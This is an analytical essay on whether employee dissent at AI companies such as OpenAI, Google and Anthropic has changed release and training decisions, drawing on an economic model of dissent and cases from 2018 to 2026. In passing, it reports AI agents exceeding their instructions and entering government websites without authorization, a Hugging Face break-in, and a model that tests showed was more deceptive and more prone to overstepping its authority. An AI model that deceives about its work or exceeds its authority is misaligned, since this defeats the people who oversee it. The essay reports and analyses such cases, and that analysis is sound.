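Staff can influence a decision without resigning if their employer needs their effort. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), by Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar, models this with one person who chooses a project and another who carries it out. The chooser has better information but also a favourite project. The implementer sees the choice and decides how hard to work. The project succeeds only if it was the right one and the implementer makes the effort.

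Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. An executive can release a model now or wait for two months of further safety work, and would rather release now. Let *a* be the chance that waiting is the right choice, *B* the executive's gain from a success, and *e* the chance that staff make the effort. The executive waits if

$$a\,B_{\text{wait}}\,e_{\text{wait}} > (1-a)\,B_{\text{now}}\,e_{\text{now}}$$

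Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that waiting is right, but the executive values success three times as much if it comes from releasing now. If staff have a 60% chance of making the effort either way, the expected value to the executive is 0.7 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.42 for waiting and 0.3 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.54 for releasing, so the executive goes against the evidence and releases. If staff believe in waiting and would have a 90% chance of making the effort for that option, the value of waiting rises to 0.63, and the executive waits without staff having to win an argument or hold a veto.

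The drawback is that reluctant staff make success less likely when the evidence favours an immediate release by the same 70%. The executive goes ahead, and the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. With enthusiasts, it would have been 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

Dissent has a second benefit in the full economic model. When staff know that their reluctance forces their boss to consider the evidence, they take an order to release the AI model as a sign that the evidence is good, and they work harder. They would learn nothing from the order if they knew that the boss would give it regardless. Landier and his colleagues found that dissent is most likely to do more good than harm when uncertainty is high and information is useful. Both conditions seem to hold in AI development.

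Some evidence supports the general idea. The same economists, with Julien Sauvagnat, found in a 2013 study that companies were more profitable when more of their top executives had joined before the current chief executive, and so presumably owed that person less. But the study measured profits and shareholder returns, which may have little to do with safety. The pattern may also arise because well-run companies keep their executives longer.

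The model partly fits AI companies, because managers can't easily tell whether researchers are working at full effort, and many researchers care what their work leads to. Its assumptions about information fit less well, because the people who test an AI system often know more about its dangers than executives do.

A bigger problem is the model's assumption that the boss wants the project to succeed and loses if it fails. An AI release can succeed commercially while putting outsiders at risk, in which case the boss's wish for success doesn't protect them. Reluctant staff can still make the release slower or worse, but only if the company needs those particular people. Releasing a finished AI system takes far less of their effort than building it did, so their influence is probably greatest early on, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

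The company can also hire people who agree with its leaders, or use AI instead. In August 2026, OpenAI expected AI models to drive most of its security work soon. If AI also takes over much of the research, executives will need fewer people willing to do it, and staff could lose the leverage they get from refusing, just as the systems become more dangerous.

### How far the comparison holds

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with older industries is that AI developers have fewer agreed criteria for failure. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away and compare it with a limit. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that a model had reached one of its danger thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that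 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of one major kind continues. It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

An AI company employee who objects may therefore have no measurement to cite and no accepted limit to compare it with. Executives may sincerely disagree about whether there is any danger, and more of the objections may turn out to be wrong.

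But the older cases were less clear-cut than they look in hindsight. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger either, and NASA kept moving the limit for the O-rings. An AI company can also put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, which is the rule Thiokol's engineers needed. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Some AI dangers also show up in tests, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, and staff can point to that kind of evidence without first agreeing on how AI would cause a catastrophe.

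AI staff have more bargaining power than most of the engineers in the older cases. Most of those engineers also had scarce knowledge, but few had rival employers competing for them as heavily as AI companies compete for staff. This may partly make up for AI staff's lack of a veto, at least for senior researchers who act together. It helps contractors and junior evaluators much less, and it depends on a job market that could change quickly.

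Because they have competitors, AI executives can also give an answer that NASA's managers couldn't: a delay may only let a less careful company go first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take rivals' models into account when they judge how much risk a release would add. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival's release, it must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. An OpenAI employee who hears this argument can ask to see the confirmation.

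## What staff objections at AI companies have changed

Staff at AI companies have used their bargaining power in public several times since 2018 and have sometimes won. Their clearest victories concerned a military contract, a chief executive's job and the terms for leaving the company. There is much less evidence that staff objections have stopped a company from training or releasing a model.

### Google and Project Maven

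In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed the letter, and roughly a dozen resigned.

The employees who objected had no formal say over contracts, but Google competed hard for engineers and cared about its reputation. The contract was reportedly worth only millions of dollars, while Google's annual revenue exceeded $100 billion. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It then published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

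The protest almost certainly caused the change, since Google had sought the contract and hoped for more like it. The employees also had an easier case to make than most engineers who raise safety objections. They objected to the purpose of the work, which anyone could judge without test data, and did not have to show that a system would fail.

The staff's victory was partial, and some of it did not last. Google completed the existing contract and kept selling other services to the military, while the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The pledge was voluntary, so Google could withdraw it once military work looked more attractive and the protest was long over.

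### The threat that restored Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat in November 2023, but on behalf of their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had fired him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

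Altman returned within five days, and most of the old board left. He still runs the company. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but if they had stood by the decision, they might have lost almost all of the company's staff.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the board could have used those five days to return to slow, cautious development. Most employees preferred a conventional startup, partly because its commercial prospects would make their shares worth millions of dollars. Money probably wasn't their only reason, since the board had explained itself badly and many were loyal to Altman. Even Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had backed the firing, signed the letter.

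The 2023 OpenAI episode shows that AI staff can defeat their board when nearly all of them agree and another employer is ready to hire them. People who raise a safety objection seldom have either advantage. Their colleagues may not believe in the danger, and a delay could reduce the value of everyone's shares. The staff's power also weakened the board, one of the few bodies that could have overruled the chief executive on safety.

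### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold note that the terms covered even criticism based on public facts and would have applied indefinitely.

Very few people had objected openly, but they had documents, and the terms were hard to defend once the public could read them. OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce them. It may have acted so fast because it gave up little and didn't have to delay any product. The law didn't change, so another AI company could write similar terms. Bullock and Arnold add that the threat of a lawsuit can silence a former employee even if the company would probably lose it.

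A few weeks later, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity.

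The signatories had little leverage beyond publicity. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important and would keep talking to governments and civil society, but it made no new commitments. The company did create an anonymous hotline, but Platformer mentioned it the day the letter came out, so the letter probably wasn't the cause.

Platformer also criticized the group for offering few details. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its organizers, made only one specific complaint to the New York Times, about whether Microsoft had properly tested a version of GPT-4 before using it in its search engine. The confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, which left outsiders with little to investigate.

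The letter and the row over exit agreements probably had more effect on legislators than on the companies. Bullock and Arnold credit the row with helping to persuade legislators that AI staff needed protection, which led to the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. California's legislature also passed a rule on anonymous internal channels that is close to one of the letter's demands.

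Neither dispute delayed a model. That spring, according to three people quoted in a Sun Journal report, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4 Omni could launch in May. The model launched that month. Feeling rushed is different from objecting and being overruled, but OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, so anyone who wanted to object would have known that their leaders were already planning to celebrate the launch.

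### Seven delays in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic postponed or paused work on several models, and staff had a possible role in some of these decisions.

| What the company delayed | Main reason given | Known role of staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for weeks before July | US government concerns about cybersecurity | None reported |
| Some OpenAI training, for two weeks in August | Break-in at Hugging Face | Some people credited a staff letter |
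| Some Anthropic training, for several weeks in the summer | Two incidents, one during a British government test | Some people credited the same letter |
| OpenAI's Astra, from August | Tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities | Staff ran the tests |
| Training of OpenAI's most advanced models, from September | Agents had exceeded their instructions | None reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Poor results in tests of its behaviour | Researchers voiced concerns |
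| Anthropic's next model, by at least six weeks from November | Better security and alignment wanted first | None reported |

Some delays can be explained without staff objections. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributes the first one to the US government. OpenAI slowed Astra in August because its own Preparedness Framework required better safeguards before development could continue at full speed (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Employees produced the evidence, but because of the rule, they did not have to persuade anyone that it called for a delay. This may be the best way for staff to influence a release, though it depends on the company keeping the rule.

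In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a staff letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Because the letter does not ask any one company to delay, it avoids the usual objection that a delay only lets a less careful company go first.

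OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training soon afterwards. Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. One was the commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked on X whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story".

The evidence that the letter caused the pauses is weak. Both companies were responding to incidents with their own AI agents, and according to Nolan, such incidents also prompted the letter. If the incidents caused both, the companies would have paused even if no executive had read the letter. The letter also did not ask for a pause.

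It's also doubtful whether the letter counts as dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Staff don't have to win over management when their chief executive signs the same letter. Such a letter can still be useful if executives want to slow down but fear being the only ones. John Schulman, a prominent signatory, hoped it would establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

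The letter seems to have influenced what executives talked about. When Anthropic announced its pause, it mentioned that many employees had signed the letter, and it promised to say how it would contribute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then adopted the letter's phrase as his goal and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He attributed his change of mind to faster AI progress and the Hugging Face incident. But the letter's request remained unmet in late November, when Amodei was still proposing pacing as a principle for future legislation.

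### The model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to a public case of staff objections stopping a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 it was holding the model back because of security concerns its researchers had voiced. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

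Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that in the tests the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its authority in pursuit of a task. Each tendency makes the other worse, since a model that hides its overstepping is harder to catch. Jackson describes the October release as scrapped and Beaumont calls it delayed, but either way OpenAI remained free to release an improved successor.

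OpenAI's researchers had better evidence than many engineers in older industries. They could observe the behaviour that worried them, while Roger Boisjoly had to argue from soot on a few O-rings. The tests are good evidence that the problem was real, though they don't show how much harm the model would have done in public use.

It is much less clear that the researchers changed the decision. Neither account says how many of them objected, or that any executive wanted to go ahead despite the results. Jain was herself a manager. The week before, OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models after its agents entered government websites without authorization. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model with bad test results that autumn would have been awkward for OpenAI even if its researchers had not objected.

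On the night of the review before shuttle flight STS-119, a reporter recorded that two senior managers had wanted to launch and had lost the argument. No comparable account is public for GPT-6.1 Astra. A record of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and of what executives had planned before they heard it, would largely settle whether internal objections changed the decision.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The case supports this argument even if the researchers' advice was decisive, because executives could have rejected it and gone ahead with the release without any outside body's approval.

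### The October dismissals

Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

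OpenAI denied punishing the three dismissed employees for speaking out and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

Each of the three gave a different account of what had happened to them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had granted it for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still check what a model is doing, for instance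 by reading its written reasoning. He said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three OpenAI bodies responsible for safety, including the Safety Advisory Group. They deny leaking to the press and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

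Outsiders can't yet tell which side is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three have an interest in defending their conduct. Both sides may be partly right. According to the letter, internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", so a researcher could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule, perhaps one that managers had not made clear. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because she says she reported the problem to the executive within minutes and also told the IT department.

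The dispute matters for future objections because it concerns contact with outsiders, though neither side has publicly described it as being about a specific model that the three had tried to stop. An investigator such as METR needs employees who will explain what the records mean, and those employees may become more guarded if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues report such fear, but they had already left and don't say how many people felt it.

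They also had little leverage left. Wang urged the remaining employees to take a stand, and Forlini describes continuing controversy among them but no threat to leave like the one that restored Altman. By 9 October, the letter's known effect was a public reply from OpenAI defending the dismissals. OpenAI had not reinstated anyone or given specific reasons, and there is no public evidence that the letter changed the company's rules on working with outsiders.

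### Anthropic's training delay

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively".

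The explanation does not mention pressure from staff, and no public evidence shows that it played a part. Many Anthropic employees had signed the July letter, but so had Amodei, who had since argued for slower development. The employees may have encouraged him, or he may have wanted to delay anyway.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another way staff influence companies. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company might adopt a precaution to attract researchers before anyone inside has objected to its absence.

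Amodei's claim is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff, but he has a business interest in making it and gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but sees a risk that candidates will praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rival companies about how much it matters to recruits.

### Why a success could stay hidden

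No public case clearly shows AI staff stopping a release or training run that executives wanted to go ahead with. Such cases may still exist, because AI companies can keep them quiet unusually easily. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model lies about its work and persuades a manager to spend three more weeks retraining it. A shuttle launch has a public countdown, but if the company had never announced a release date for the model, outsiders would not know it had been delayed.

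The people involved also have reasons to keep quiet. An employee who won the argument may want to be trusted the next time, and one who tells a reporter about it could be fired for sharing confidential information. Executives would rather present a delay as their own prudence than admit that staff had to persuade them, especially as OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public in 2026. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic is sometimes forced into decisions, both good and bad, "in ways that are not obvious".

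But the same secrecy hides objections that executives overruled. The lack of known successes is therefore weak evidence of how often staff succeed, and it is no reason to assume that many successes are hidden.

Outside evaluators with employee-like access could provide better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, whose job includes checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They could also record what staff recommended before each major release and what executives then decided. Even a yearly count, without confidential details, would show whether objections had changed any decisions.
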